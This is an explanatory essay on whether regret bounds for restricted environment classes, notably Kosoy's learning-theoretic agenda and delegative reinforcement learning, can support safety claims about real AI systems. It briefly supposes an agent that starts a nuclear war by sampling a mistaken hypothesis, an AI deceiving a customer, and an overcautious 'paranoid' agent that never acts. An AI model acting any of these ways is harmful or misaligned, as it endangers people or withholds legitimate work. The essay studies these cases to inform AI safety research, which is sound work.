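# Do regret bounds for restricted environment classes bear on the safety of real AI systems?

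## Regret, environment classes and what a bound promises

Regret measures how much a decision-maker loses by not knowing its environment. It is the reward that an optimal agent could expect if it knew the environment from the start, minus the reward that the learning agent can expect. A regret bound is a theorem that sets an upper limit on this difference. Statisticians and computer scientists have been proving such theorems since the 1980s, and the algorithms behind them now help to place advertisements and route internet traffic. In 2018 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed regret bounds as a foundation for AI safety. Her programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, begins with bounds for very simple environments and extends them step by step. Whether the resulting theorems bear on a real AI system depends largely on their exact definitions and conditions.

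### Agents, environments and horizons

In this theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions. At each step it picks one, and the environment produces an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The reward can be a signal that somebody sends from outside or a formula that scores what happened. The agent's policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has seen so far, sometimes with some randomness.

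The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, builds a finite MDP from a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, a table of transition probabilities, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Chess comes close, since the board shows a player nearly everything that matters.

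In a card game with discards lying face down, the player can't see the full state. Theorists model such cases as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is an MDP whose state is hidden from the agent. The agent gets only observations that depend on the state, so it has to work with a belief state, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and update it as evidence comes in. Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and its operator starts out 90% confident that it is sound. A sound machine rattles on 10% of days and a worn one on 60%. After one day of rattling, the probability that the machine is worn rises from 10% to 40%. One can rewrite any POMDP as an MDP whose states are belief states, but there are infinitely many belief states, even for a machine with only two conditions, and many theorems need the number of states to be finite.

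The horizon is the number of steps over which reward counts. Sometimes it is just a fixed number of rounds. In other work, Kosoy's included, later rewards count for less: a reward n steps ahead gets the weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies a little below 1, and the horizon is then about 1/(1−γ). An agent with γ = 0.99 in effect looks 100 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.999 looks 1,000 steps ahead. Multiplying the discounted sum of rewards by 1−γ keeps it between 0 and 1 whatever the horizon. Write EU(π, M) for the expected value of that scaled sum when policy π acts in environment M, and π* for the best policy in M. Then

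Reg(π, M) = EU(π*, M) − EU(π, M).

Normalised regret is 0 when the learner does as well as the agent that knew everything, and 1 when the learner loses all the available value.

### A bandit with numbers

The simplest environment has a single state, so the agent's actions don't affect what it faces next. This is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. Suppose machine A pays a dollar on 60% of pulls and machine B on 50%, but the player doesn't know this. An informed player would always pull A, so each pull of B costs ten cents in expectation. The regret after n pulls is ten cents times the expected number of pulls of B.

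A player who chooses each pull by coin toss has a regret of $50 after 1,000 pulls and $50,000 after a million. The player never improves, so this regret is linear, meaning it grows in proportion to the horizon. A player who learns has sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the horizon, so the average loss per pull shrinks towards zero.

One family of algorithms that achieves this is called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". For each machine, the algorithm takes the average payout so far and adds a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the machine is pulled more. It then pulls the machine with the higher total, so it may choose a machine because it has paid well or because the player knows little about it. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) prove that with two machines the algorithm's regret (which they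 call pseudo-regret) is at most (2α/Δ) ln n + α/(α−2). Here Δ is the gap between the two average payouts and α is a setting of the algorithm that must be larger than 2. With α = 3 and a gap of ten cents, the bound is 60 ln n + 3 dollars.

| Pulls | Regret if the player always pulls B | Regret from coin tosses | Guaranteed ceiling for UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $50 | $417 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $556 |
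| 100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $694 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $832 |

At a million pulls the guarantee is excellent, because the player gives up at most $832 of an expected $600,000. At 1,000 pulls it is worthless, because the bound exceeds the $100 the player would lose by always choosing machine B, which is the worst possible result. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. This one stays vacuous until about 5,200 pulls, and it doesn't guarantee a better result than choosing machines by coin toss until about 11,300.

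The algorithm may still play well in the early rounds, because the bound is only an upper limit and the true regret may be far below it. Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also give a proof: any strategy that learns reliably on all machines of this type must in the long run have a regret of at least about 4.9 ln n dollars on this pair. The upper limit is about twelve times higher, but a refined algorithm called KL-UCB has a guarantee that nearly matches the lower one. The least regret a reliable learner can achieve is therefore known almost exactly for bandits, though this is less often true as environments become richer.

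### Why a bound always names a class

The $832 figure holds for machines whose payout rates stay fixed. If the casino's owner sets every payout instead, the player can do much worse. UCB follows fixed rules, so an owner who knows them can work out which machine the player will choose next, make that one pay nothing and make the other pay a dollar. The player earns nothing. But the machines together offer a dollar every round, so one of them offers at least half the total, and a player who always chose that machine would have collected it. After a million pulls, the regret is at least $500,000. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that an owner can do this to any algorithm that doesn't use randomness.

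The remedy is to randomise. The Exp3 algorithm picks a machine at random on each pull, with probabilities that shift towards the one with the better estimated record. A bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove in their survey keeps its regret below about $1,665 for two machines and a million pulls, even in the rigged casino. This wider guarantee is weaker in two ways. The ceiling is twice as high, and the algorithm is compared only with the best single machine, although a player who foresaw each payout would do far better.

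An algorithm's regret depends on the environment, so every regret bound refers to an environment class, the set of environments for which the theorem holds. A class is learnable if a single algorithm, which may depend on the horizon, has normalised regret that tends to zero in every member of the class as the horizon grows. A very small example shows that the class of all environments is not learnable, so any guarantee that normalised regret tends to zero must assume something about the environment.

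In a thought experiment, an agent faces two buttons, A and B. One sends it permanently to heaven and the other permanently to hell, and nothing indicates which is which. If it presses neither within a minute, it goes to hell anyway. The environment is either X, where A leads to heaven, or Y, where B does. An algorithm that presses A with probability p and B otherwise has normalised regret 1−p in X and p in Y. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least a half in at least one of the environments. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent can only learn which button is which by pressing one, and that can't be undone.

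X and Y are both trivial to program, so the class of all computable environments, meaning everything that a computer program could simulate, contains them both. No algorithm can learn this class, because no algorithm can learn a class that contains both X and Y. Each is learnable by itself, since the policy "press A" has zero regret in X and "press B" has zero regret in Y.

Regret counts only the losses that a better-informed agent could have avoided, so the conclusion no longer holds if the outcome is random rather than unknown. Suppose a fair coin inside the panel decides, after the press, which button was the good one. There is now only one environment, and even the best possible agent lands in heaven only half the time. Pressing either button therefore has zero regret, although the chance of hell is the same as before.

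A state like hell on this panel is a trap: once the agent has entered it, the agent permanently loses value whatever it does next. In Kosoy's simpler example, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever. If the class also contains an environment in which a and b swap roles, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two. An inescapable state is not a trap if the optimal agent would end up there as well, as with the heat death of the universe, because entering it then adds no regret. For a fixed horizon, whether something is a trap becomes a matter of degree, since it depends on whether an action forfeits a substantial share of the value the agent could still obtain.

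### Resets, and worlds without traps

Most of the literature gets round the two buttons in one of two ways.

The most direct restriction is to assume that the environment contains no traps. In a common version of this assumption, the agent can get from any state to any other in a reasonable number of steps. Every mistake then loses only a finite amount of reward, so the agent can try everything often enough to find out what works. Taken literally, the assumption excludes any world in which something can break permanently.

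The alternative is episodic learning, which divides time into episodes. In the simplest form, the environment returns to its starting state after each one. These resets make the two-button problem easy, because the agent can press A in the first episode, see what happens, and press the better button from then on. At worst it spends one episode in hell, and over 1,000 episodes its average regret is at most 0.001. A subtler form has no physical reset. Instead, it compares the learner in each episode with an agent that acts optimally from then on but starts in the situation the learner's earlier actions have produced. An agent that fell into a trap in the third episode then incurs little regret in the fourth, because no agent could do better from inside the trap. Kosoy points out that algorithms achieving sublinear regret of this kind over sufficiently general classes eventually enter every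 trap they encounter.

In one-life learning there are no resets, and regret is measured against an agent that acted well from the first step. This is the demanding case and the one that matters for safety. Kosoy's examples are a spacecraft, surgery and rescue work, where a simulator may miss details of the physical world and a fatal mistake cannot be undone. The agent must then know something in advance about where the traps are, or have access to someone who does, such as an advisor it can hand a decision to.

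### When the true environment is missing from the class

A theorem about a class of environments does not apply to environments outside it. The assumption that the true environment belongs to the class is called realizability, and the proofs rely on it heavily. Many learning algorithms keep a list of hypotheses, each with a probability, and update the probabilities as observations arrive. If the list includes the truth and the agent sees enough evidence to tell the hypotheses apart, the false ones lose probability and the agent ends up acting on the true one. If the truth is missing, the agent may settle on a hypothesis that fits most of what it has seen but fails exactly where a decision depends on it. The rigged casino poses this problem for UCB, whose guarantee assumes fixed payout rates.

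Realizability cannot hold exactly for an agent in the physical world. The agent can only consider hypotheses simple enough for it to compute with. The world contains the computer the agent runs on and much else, so a complete and exact description of the world will not fit inside that computer. One response is to use incomplete models, which are hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified.

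### From low regret to low harm

A regret bound describes an agent's performance, and it bears on safety only if we also assume that the reward expresses what people want. Under that assumption, any outcome people would regard as a disaster has very low reward, so an agent with low regret cannot cause it often.

A regret bound that looks small as a measure of performance can still allow an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Suppose that an accident would destroy half of the value attainable over the whole horizon, and that a well-informed agent would avoid it. If the normalised regret is at most 0.01, the probability of the accident is at most 2%, because a higher probability would by itself push the regret above the bound. This is a real guarantee, but it would be unacceptable for a power station. To guarantee a probability of at most one in a million, the bound would have to be 0.0000005.

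What a regret bound promises depends largely on the premise about the reward. If the reward leaves out something that people care about, low regret means only that the agent is good at the wrong task. Part of the learning-theoretic agenda therefore studies agents that must learn the reward from people. Their regret is measured against the true reward, which they never see directly. Another limit is that regret, as defined here, is an expectation. For UCB, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the loss in a single run usually stays near its expected value, but that the probability of a loss proportional to the whole horizon falls only as a power of the number of pulls. That risk hardly matters with slot machines, but it would matter a good deal if there were only one run.

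Critics doubt that these guarantees carry over to real systems, most often because they consider the assumptions false. Deployed AI models do not face a finite set of fully observable states. They act in a world that has traps and no resets, and no class that anyone can write down contains that world. A theorem with a false premise is still true, but it does not apply to the case at hand. Defenders answer that the strong assumptions are a starting point and that later theorems will weaken them. This prediction can be checked against the theorems that exist.

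Another objection is that even when a bound's assumptions hold, the bound may be too loose to be useful. If a textbook guarantee for two slot machines rules nothing out until after more than 5,000 pulls, a bound for an environment with millions of states may need more experience than any agent will ever have. Even for bandits, the problem remains. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) describes a significant gap between the standard formulas and UCB's actual regret. When the machines are nearly equal, choosing the worse one loses little, so the true regret must be small, but the Lai–Robbins formula predicts a large one. The usual worst-case bound gives little information about the particular machines being played. A vacuous bound is compatible with both excellent and terrible behaviour, so it cannot support a safety claim.

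The remaining objection is that the theory may not apply to the AI systems now in use. Regret bounds are proved for particular algorithms, which typically keep explicit hypotheses or estimates and update them by a known rule. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks, and training them adjusts billions of numbers without keeping any such explicit list. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for finding the best setting of those numbers in the general case, and doubt that one exists. Yet training works well in practice, so the general theory must be missing whatever makes the practical cases easy. Defenders reply that any competent learner, including a neural network, must have low regret on some natural class of environments, but that nobody has yet worked out which class or how fast the regret falls. Until somebody does, a bound proved for an algorithm with explicit hypotheses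 is no evidence about neural networks.

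## The argument for starting with simple environments and relaxing the assumptions

In 2018 Kosoy described her results so far as coarse and her models as grossly oversimplified, and she did not claim that the first theorems of her agenda would cover a real AI system. Her argument for proving them anyway is about method, and it starts from the possibility that a mistake with advanced AI could be final.

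### Why Kosoy wants proofs

Engineers usually learn from failures, but if the first serious failure of a highly capable AI is a catastrophe, its builders will have had little chance to test their assumptions. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy gave two reasons why they may not. A trend can hold until the system's behaviour changes abruptly, and developers may switch to a new algorithm that the old measurements don't apply to.

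A proof that an AI is safe would still leave some uncertainty, but Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a status report on the programme, that it would reduce the problem to becoming confident in a model's assumptions. Without a proof, the case for safety is a series of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. She compares a safety proof to those in cryptography, which show that a protocol is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Even then, she notes, the protocol doesn't protect someone who uses a birthday as a password, so people would still have to check that an AI's implementation satisfies the proof's assumptions.

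The comparison with cryptography is weaker when it comes to testing assumptions. Anyone with a computer can attack the mathematical problem behind a cipher, so a false assumption has a fair chance of being discovered. An assumption such as "the human supervisor never takes a catastrophic action" concerns people and the physical world, and a rigorous test of it might require letting a catastrophe happen.

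Kosoy doesn't expect proofs to cover every part of the finished system. Researchers would have to estimate some quantities, especially those that involve people, and leave cautious margins for error. The system could also use heuristics, methods that work in practice but haven't been proved to work, to add capability, as long as they don't invalidate any assumption of the risk analysis. If a heuristic fails, the AI should be weak rather than dangerous. Today's neural networks don't meet this condition, because a single training process, developed largely by trial and error, shapes both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

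The same priorities explain why the algorithms in Kosoy's papers often look impractical. She first asks what guarantee a safe agent should satisfy, and uses an algorithm mainly to show that some agent can satisfy it. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, calls this strategy "desiderata-first". His own strategy is "algorithms-first". He starts with one kind of algorithm that might plausibly scale to human-level AI, in his case the learning algorithms of the human brain, and asks how to make it safe.

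### Solving a simple model and then attacking it

Kosoy's method is successive approximation. Researchers begin with a model that is far too simple but captures some key aspect of the problem. Once they have solved it, they challenge its assumptions and build a better model. They repeat this until they can find no obvious shortcoming in the model and no way to improve it.

A very simple model can still be useful if it contains the difficulty being studied. In a bandit problem, an agent must learn by trial which action gives the most reward, but no single action can do permanent harm, so better bandit theorems would not show how to avoid irreversible mistakes. An environment with two states, one of them a trap that the agent cannot leave, is almost as simple and does include that difficulty.

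Kosoy also simplifies by postponing computing time. She would first establish how much an agent can learn from its observations with unlimited computation. Next, she would look for "weakly feasible" algorithms, whose running time grows at most polynomially with the number of hypotheses. Finally, she would look for "strongly feasible" algorithms, which handle the full space of hypotheses in polynomial time, even though it may be exponentially large.

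A weakly feasible algorithm can take far longer to run than a strongly feasible one. If it takes 20 yes-or-no facts to describe an environment, there are about a million possible environments, and a computer can go through them one by one. With 300 facts there are about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A weakly feasible algorithm may need a step for each of them. A strongly feasible one whose running time grew with the cube of the number of facts would need about 27 million steps. In 2018, the only strongly feasible algorithms with guarantees that Kosoy knew of were for narrow settings, such as environments with a small number of states.

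Kosoy leaves this until last because neural networks work well in practice, which suggests that a general barrier need not block the cases that matter. But this order puts the work closest to deployed systems at the end, so the programme needs time. Kosoy told Petillo that she thought AI capable of posing an existential risk was still multiple decades away. Someone who expects it much sooner has less reason to accept her order of work, even if the mathematics is sound.

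The environments become more realistic in steps as well. Finite MDPs come first because theorists already know how to prove bounds for them. POMDPs, which add hidden states, matter for safety because a human supervisor can't know every trap in the physical world but may well know which actions are too risky given their beliefs about it.

Incomplete models then remove the need for a hypothesis that describes the whole world. Kosoy's idea is to divide an infinite set of states into a finite number of cells and let an imaginary opponent choose the exact state within a cell after each step. For the machine that may be sound or worn, an agent could track only that the probability of wear lies between 40% and 50%, and prepare for the worst value in that range. If the cells correctly describe what can happen, the guarantee holds whatever the exact value is. A finite model could therefore support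 a valid conclusion about an infinite world. Kosoy thought that this might make a separate theory of POMDPs unnecessary. She also expected people to work on many of these problems in parallel, so the order is only rough.

Hierarchical structure is the most ambitious addition. The world has processes and structures of different speeds and sizes, and general laws as well as local details. Physicists could study everyday matter without knowing string theory because the different scales are largely separate. Kosoy hopes that theorems can use this structure. Most known regret bounds have what she calls a "trial and error" form, in which the agent needs many resets, or many periods long enough for the environment to settle, before the guarantee means much. An agent that had learned the general laws first might get a new task right at the first attempt, which is necessary in a world with traps.

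In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy lists three problems with the hypothesis classes that have efficient learning algorithms. They exclude traps, they usually give no preference to simple explanations, and they are too poor to contain sophisticated models of the real world. She wrote that she had met no obstacle that made her doubt the whole endeavour, but that most of the work lay ahead and she could not easily say whether a solution would arrive in time. The programme has continued since. Her running page of notes, *Vanessa Kosoy’s Shortform*, links to calls from February 2025 and January 2026 for people to mentor.

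The method also assumes that intelligence has a simple core, because no sequence of simple models will converge on a large collection of unrelated tricks. Kosoy's evidence for such a core is that evolution shaped people for a prehistoric environment and they nevertheless reached the moon, which would be a remarkable coincidence if each human ability worked only on the problem that produced it. A commenter preferred a middle view, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help with a fairly broad range of tasks. Kosoy found this plausible, but replied that only a few of them may matter for the coarse properties her theorems describe, such as whether running time is polynomial. Safety depends on finer properties too, so even if she is right, the theory might explain intelligence long before it can give a useful estimate of a risk.

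### The 2018 dispute over learnable classes

Since no algorithm can learn the class of all computable environments, Kosoy needs a reason to believe that our world belongs to a smaller class that an algorithm can learn. In 2018 she tentatively suggested that humanity lives in a favourable environment, where one person or a small group can rarely ruin everything for everyone. History would then resemble episodic learning, with each human life as an episode.

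One critic disagreed. This was apparently the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, whom Kosoy credits with a correction in the same discussion. The critic argued that people avoid some disasters by thinking ahead, and that nobody can learn to prevent nuclear war by trial and error. The critic was happy for researchers to study environments in which an agent can always learn about a trap before reaching it, but objected to treating algorithms that handle only such environments as safe to run in our world. The critic did not expect our world to be one of those environments.

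One of the examples concerned posterior sampling, an algorithm that picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and for a while does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial, perhaps because the war would destroy other dangerous technology. It then has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picks a hypothesis. If its beliefs stay the same, it is more likely than not to start one within 14 picks.

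Kosoy answered that an agent of the kind she wanted would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first. She sketched an "optimistic" prior, a prior being the set of probabilities an agent starts with:

ξ(μ) ∝ ξ₀(μ) · exp(−β · regret in μ).

Here ξ₀(μ) is the ordinary prior probability of environment μ, and β sets the degree of optimism. The regret is that of an agent that is nearly optimal under the new prior ξ, so ξ appears on both sides of the equation and must be solved for. This makes an environment less probable if the agent would do badly there. Suppose β is 5 and a peaceful agent would lose 0.8 of the attainable value in the pro-war world and nothing in the other. The probability of the pro-war world then falls from 5% to about 0.1%.

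The critic called this a hack, with some justification, because the probability has fallen without any new evidence about war. Worse, the agent would also have high regret in an environment with a real hazard it isn't prepared for, so the formula makes the agent less inclined to believe in that hazard.

The critic suggested looking instead for physical reasons why so many traps are avoidable, such as that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and that the predictable effects of a local action mostly stay local and fade. Kosoy found these principles reasonable, and took several of them to mean that the world is effectively reversible for humanity as long as nobody applies too much "optimization power", which she loosely identified with how far a policy departs from some baseline. That exception is serious because a highly capable AI is the most likely source of such a departure.

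The critic proposed keeping both button environments in the class and giving up any guarantee about how the agent performs in a particular environment. Instead, a designer would choose one good prior, and the agent would maximise its expected reward under it. The model for this is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which treats every computer program as a possible environment and gives more weight to shorter programs. No computer can run AIXI, but the principle doesn't depend on that. The critic admitted that the right prior is hard to specify and that learning theory might help to find it.

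One of Kosoy's replies was that agents with simple priors are prone to what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". If an agent thinks it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, it never lifts the arm and never learns otherwise. Early experimenters with electricity didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, and their optimism turned out well.

Kosoy also argued that intelligence evidently works in this universe, and that a theory should explain why. An agent that does well only on average over imaginary worlds might do badly in the real one. The critic replied that evolution tried many priors and kept a good one. She accepted this but thought it incomplete, because it doesn't explain why a simple prior that suits our universe exists at all.

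Neither reply answers the objection about safety. An optimistic agent isn't safe just because a paranoid one can be too cautious to be useful. The record of past experiments comes only from worlds that survived them. Even if we could explain why human beings cope, we wouldn't know how much risk a far more powerful agent could take.

Her reply about computation has become stronger. In 2018 she suspected, without a proof, that no efficient algorithm can in general come close to the best average performance. By 2023 she reported that this problem is NP-hard when traps are possible, even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem. The critic's alternative therefore faces a computational barrier in the environments the critic recommends it for. However, a class being easier to learn is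 not evidence that our world belongs to it.

### Five links between a theorem and a safe system

To conclude from a regret bound that a particular AI system is safe, one needs all of the following.

1. The class of environments includes the one in which the system acts.
2. The theorem deals with irreversible mistakes.
3. The bound is small at the horizon that matters.
4. The deployed algorithm satisfies the theorem.
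5. The reward captures the harm.

Even if each link independently had a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain would have only a 59% chance. If any link fails, the theorem gives no reason to think the system is safe, though this doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

Developers control the training environment but not what the model encounters afterwards. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely elsewhere, for instance because its inputs change or an adversary writes the worst possible prompt. A class of environments with fixed probabilities excludes such an adversary, just as it excluded the owner of the rigged casino.

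Other people also make the world less reversible because, as Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, other agents have memories. An AI that deceives a customer can apologise, but it can't return to the state in which she had no reason to distrust it. The usual remedy is an advisor who already knows how to avoid traps, but that remedy is disputed.

Many guarantees describe only a limit, and it matters which limit. Suppose an agent discounts later rewards with γ = 0.99 and becomes perfect after 500 steps. It satisfies any guarantee about its performance in the distant future, but it may have lost all the reward from the first 500 steps, which carry more than 99% of the total weight. Kosoy avoids this problem by measuring regret over the whole run and letting γ approach 1, so that the horizon grows. This guarantee still describes only a limit, while a safety case for a particular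 system needs a numerical regret bound at a particular horizon.

As for the algorithm, Kosoy described to Petillo three ways her theory might apply to real systems. Researchers could develop a theory of deep learning and combine it with the theory of agents. They could design new algorithms with guarantees to replace deep learning. Or they could reason by analogy, as the designers of deep Q-learning did when they modelled it on Q-learning, a simpler method that has a mathematical theory. An analogy can suggest a good design, but the proof covers only the simpler method. The worry that training may produce a system with goals of its own, which Byrnes shares, also concerns the algorithm.

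Defining the reward is difficult because people care about things that the agent doesn't observe, such as how many people have malaria. A designer can replace the true quantity with its expected value given the observations, but that value averages over many possible worlds. Kosoy notes that a guarantee about the expected value doesn't necessarily imply one about the true quantity in the actual world.

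The other problem remains even if the reward is perfect, because regret is an average. Suppose an agent with full knowledge would always obtain the maximum value of 1. Three learners could then have the same normalised regret for very different reasons.

| What the learner loses | How often | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the value | Every run | 0.001 |
| Half of the value | 1 run in 500 | 0.001 |
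| All of the value | 1 run in 1,000 | 0.001 |

The learners in the top and bottom rows both satisfy a regret bound of 0.001, but most people would accept only the first. If a company ran 1,000 independent copies of the learner in the bottom row, the chance of at least one total loss would be 63%.

Giving catastrophes more weight in the reward doesn't solve this. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a million times worse than complete failure at the task. When the reward is rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, a catastrophe lowers it by nearly 1 and complete failure lowers it by about 0.000001. A bound of 0.001 still permits a catastrophe in about one run in 1,000, and it now also permits the agent to fail at its task every time. Either the bound has to be extremely small, or the theorem has to limit the probability of catastrophe separately.

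### What a theorem with false premises can still give

Impossibility results often still hold when their unrealistic assumptions are relaxed. The impossibility shown by the two buttons extends to every larger class of environments that contains them, so using a simple model makes the result stronger. Idealising the agent also strengthens the result, because whatever is impossible with unlimited computing power is also impossible with less.

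*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of the requirement that an agent's performance eventually approach the best possible in every environment of a very broad class. Roughly, the strong version requires the shortfall to approach zero, and the weak version requires only that its average over time approach zero. The paper proves that no agent can satisfy the strong version. For some ways of discounting, there is an agent that satisfies the weak version, but no computer could run it.

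Kosoy uses another impossibility result to show that learning can take very long even in a world without traps. An agent has to enter a password of 40 binary digits, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Nothing is irreversible, the rules are short, and an agent that knew the password would need only 40 steps. But there are about 1.1 trillion possible passwords, and without clues a learner has to try half of them on average. This rules out a general regret bound that grows only polynomially with the complexity of the environment and the time needed to get from one state to another. Any better bound must assume something more, for instance that the agent gets clues along the way.

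Such results apply to a real system only if it could face the bad cases. A label on one of the two buttons would remove that difficulty.

Theorems can also supply ideas. Kosoy compares her theory with thermodynamics, where understanding heat, work and entropy helps an engineer reason about engines even without calculating anything. Concepts such as traps and realizability may help AI developers in the same way. But if a theorem's premises are false, its guarantee doesn't apply to a design based on it, so evidence of safety has to come from tests of that design.

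A developer can use a theorem's premises as a list of what to check. Some are hard to check, such as whether a hypothesis class contains a good enough description of the world. The assumption that there are no traps is easier to check, and it is usually false for an agent that can send money or permanently delete files.

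## Theorems for environments where mistakes cannot be undone

Several newer theorems do not assume that the environment is free of traps. In each, the agent can consult an advisor who knows something about avoiding traps, so the objection to the theorem's assumptions now concerns the advisor rather than the environment.

### An agent that explores alone

The two-button example shows that an agent without help cannot guarantee low regret. Lattimore and Hutter studied a weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, which might still seem safe to demand. It requires only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in, even if that situation is a trap.

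Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this standard leads to the agent's destruction or incapacitation. They consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and assume that the true environment is not a "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions brings near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some point, the agent no longer gets recurring opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried, which the paper calls being incapacitated.

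The proof starts with an agent that has tried a dangerous procedure 50 times and then gives it up for good. One of the computable environments matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the 51st attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot give the procedure up. It must keep trying anything it keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt has a 1% risk of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is about 0.004%.

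One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out, but he never tried it.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, called Inq, which meets the strong standard as long as its horizon is bounded. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic agent can meet this standard, but Inq decides at random when to explore. Almost the same thing happens to an agent that only has to approach optimal performance on average over time.

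An agent could instead stop exploring when the risk looks too high. AIXI may do this, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable given their result, but it can lead to the excessive caution that Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". Cohen and colleagues prefer to let a mentor do the exploring. Their idealised agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand over to the mentor the more it expects to learn by doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of handing over falls to zero. In a simple test environment with irreversible moves and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

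### Delegating the dangerous steps

Mentee's guarantee holds only in the limit. In 2019, Kosoy had already proved a guarantee with a convergence rate, but for a much smaller class of environments. Her delegative reinforcement learning gives the agent one extra action, which lets an advisor act in its place for the current step. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the resulting state.

The environment is a finite MDP. The agent knows the reward for each state, but not how its actions change the state or how the advisor behaves. It starts with N hypotheses, each specifying every transition probability and the advisor's probability of taking each action in each state. One of the hypotheses must be true, and the agent initially treats them as equally likely.

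Under every hypothesis the advisor has to be "ε-sane", which combines two conditions:

1. The advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value. For each action, one works out the best value still attainable afterwards as the horizon grows without limit. The advisor uses only actions for which this value is as high as possible.
2. In every state, the advisor has a probability greater than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long term.

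The second condition is mild. If there are ten actions and all are safe, an advisor who picks among them at random satisfies it for any ε below 0.1. That advisor performs badly, and so would an agent that always delegated to it. To achieve low regret, the agent has to learn to do better than its advisor. The first condition is strict, because the probability of a fatal action must be exactly zero.

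The algorithm is a cautious version of posterior sampling, the method that started a war in the 2018 dispute. It works as follows.

1. Divide time into intervals of T steps. At the start of each interval, pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and adopt a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each step, look at the action this policy recommends. If every hypothesis still on the list gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in the current state, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
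3. Update the probabilities from the new state and, after a delegation, from the advisor's choice.
4. Delete every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the adopted hypothesis, spend the rest of the interval on actions that pass the test in step 2, and delegate whenever there are none.

The test in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps because a sane advisor doesn't take fatal actions. If every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking an action, and one of those hypotheses is true, the action is safe. So the agent never tries an action to see whether it is dangerous.

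Kosoy's agent can take an action in a state without having seen the advisor take it there, because observations elsewhere may already have ruled out the hypotheses under which the advisor would avoid it. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they describe the agent as repeating only what it has seen the advisor do in the same state.

Without the deletions in step 4, the agent might keep delegating because of a very unlikely hypothesis. The deletions may remove the true hypothesis, but the probability of this is at most η(N−1), which is 0.9% with ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. Kosoy lowers η as the horizon grows, so an agent that plans further ahead is also more careful.

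The agent doesn't need to delegate often, because it delegates only when it can learn something. When it delegates, at least one hypothesis with a probability of η or more disagrees with its plan, and the advisor's choice is evidence about which hypothesis is right. The agent begins with ln N nats of uncertainty, and each delegation removes, on average, at least an amount proportional to ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most proportional to ln N/(ηε).

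### One question to the advisor

In Kosoy's two-state example, which shows the method at its best, one state gives reward and the other is a trap. Under hypothesis 1, action a keeps the agent in the rewarding state and action b sends it into the trap. Under hypothesis 2, the effects are swapped. An agent on its own can only guess which hypothesis is true, so its normalised regret is at least about a half under one of them.

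In the first state, a sane advisor can take only *a* under hypothesis 1 and only *b* under hypothesis 2. Suppose the agent picks hypothesis 1, under which *a* is optimal. The advisor would never take *a* under hypothesis 2, so the agent delegates. If the advisor takes *a*, hypothesis 2 is impossible and the agent deletes it. From the second step onwards, the agent takes *a* by itself. This single delegation reduces the regret from about a half to zero.

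The agent's safety in this example depends on the advisor never taking the wrong action. Suppose the advisor takes it one time in a million, and both hypotheses allow for this. Then the advisor might take either action under either hypothesis, so both actions pass the test. The agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it without asking, and half the time it falls into the trap.

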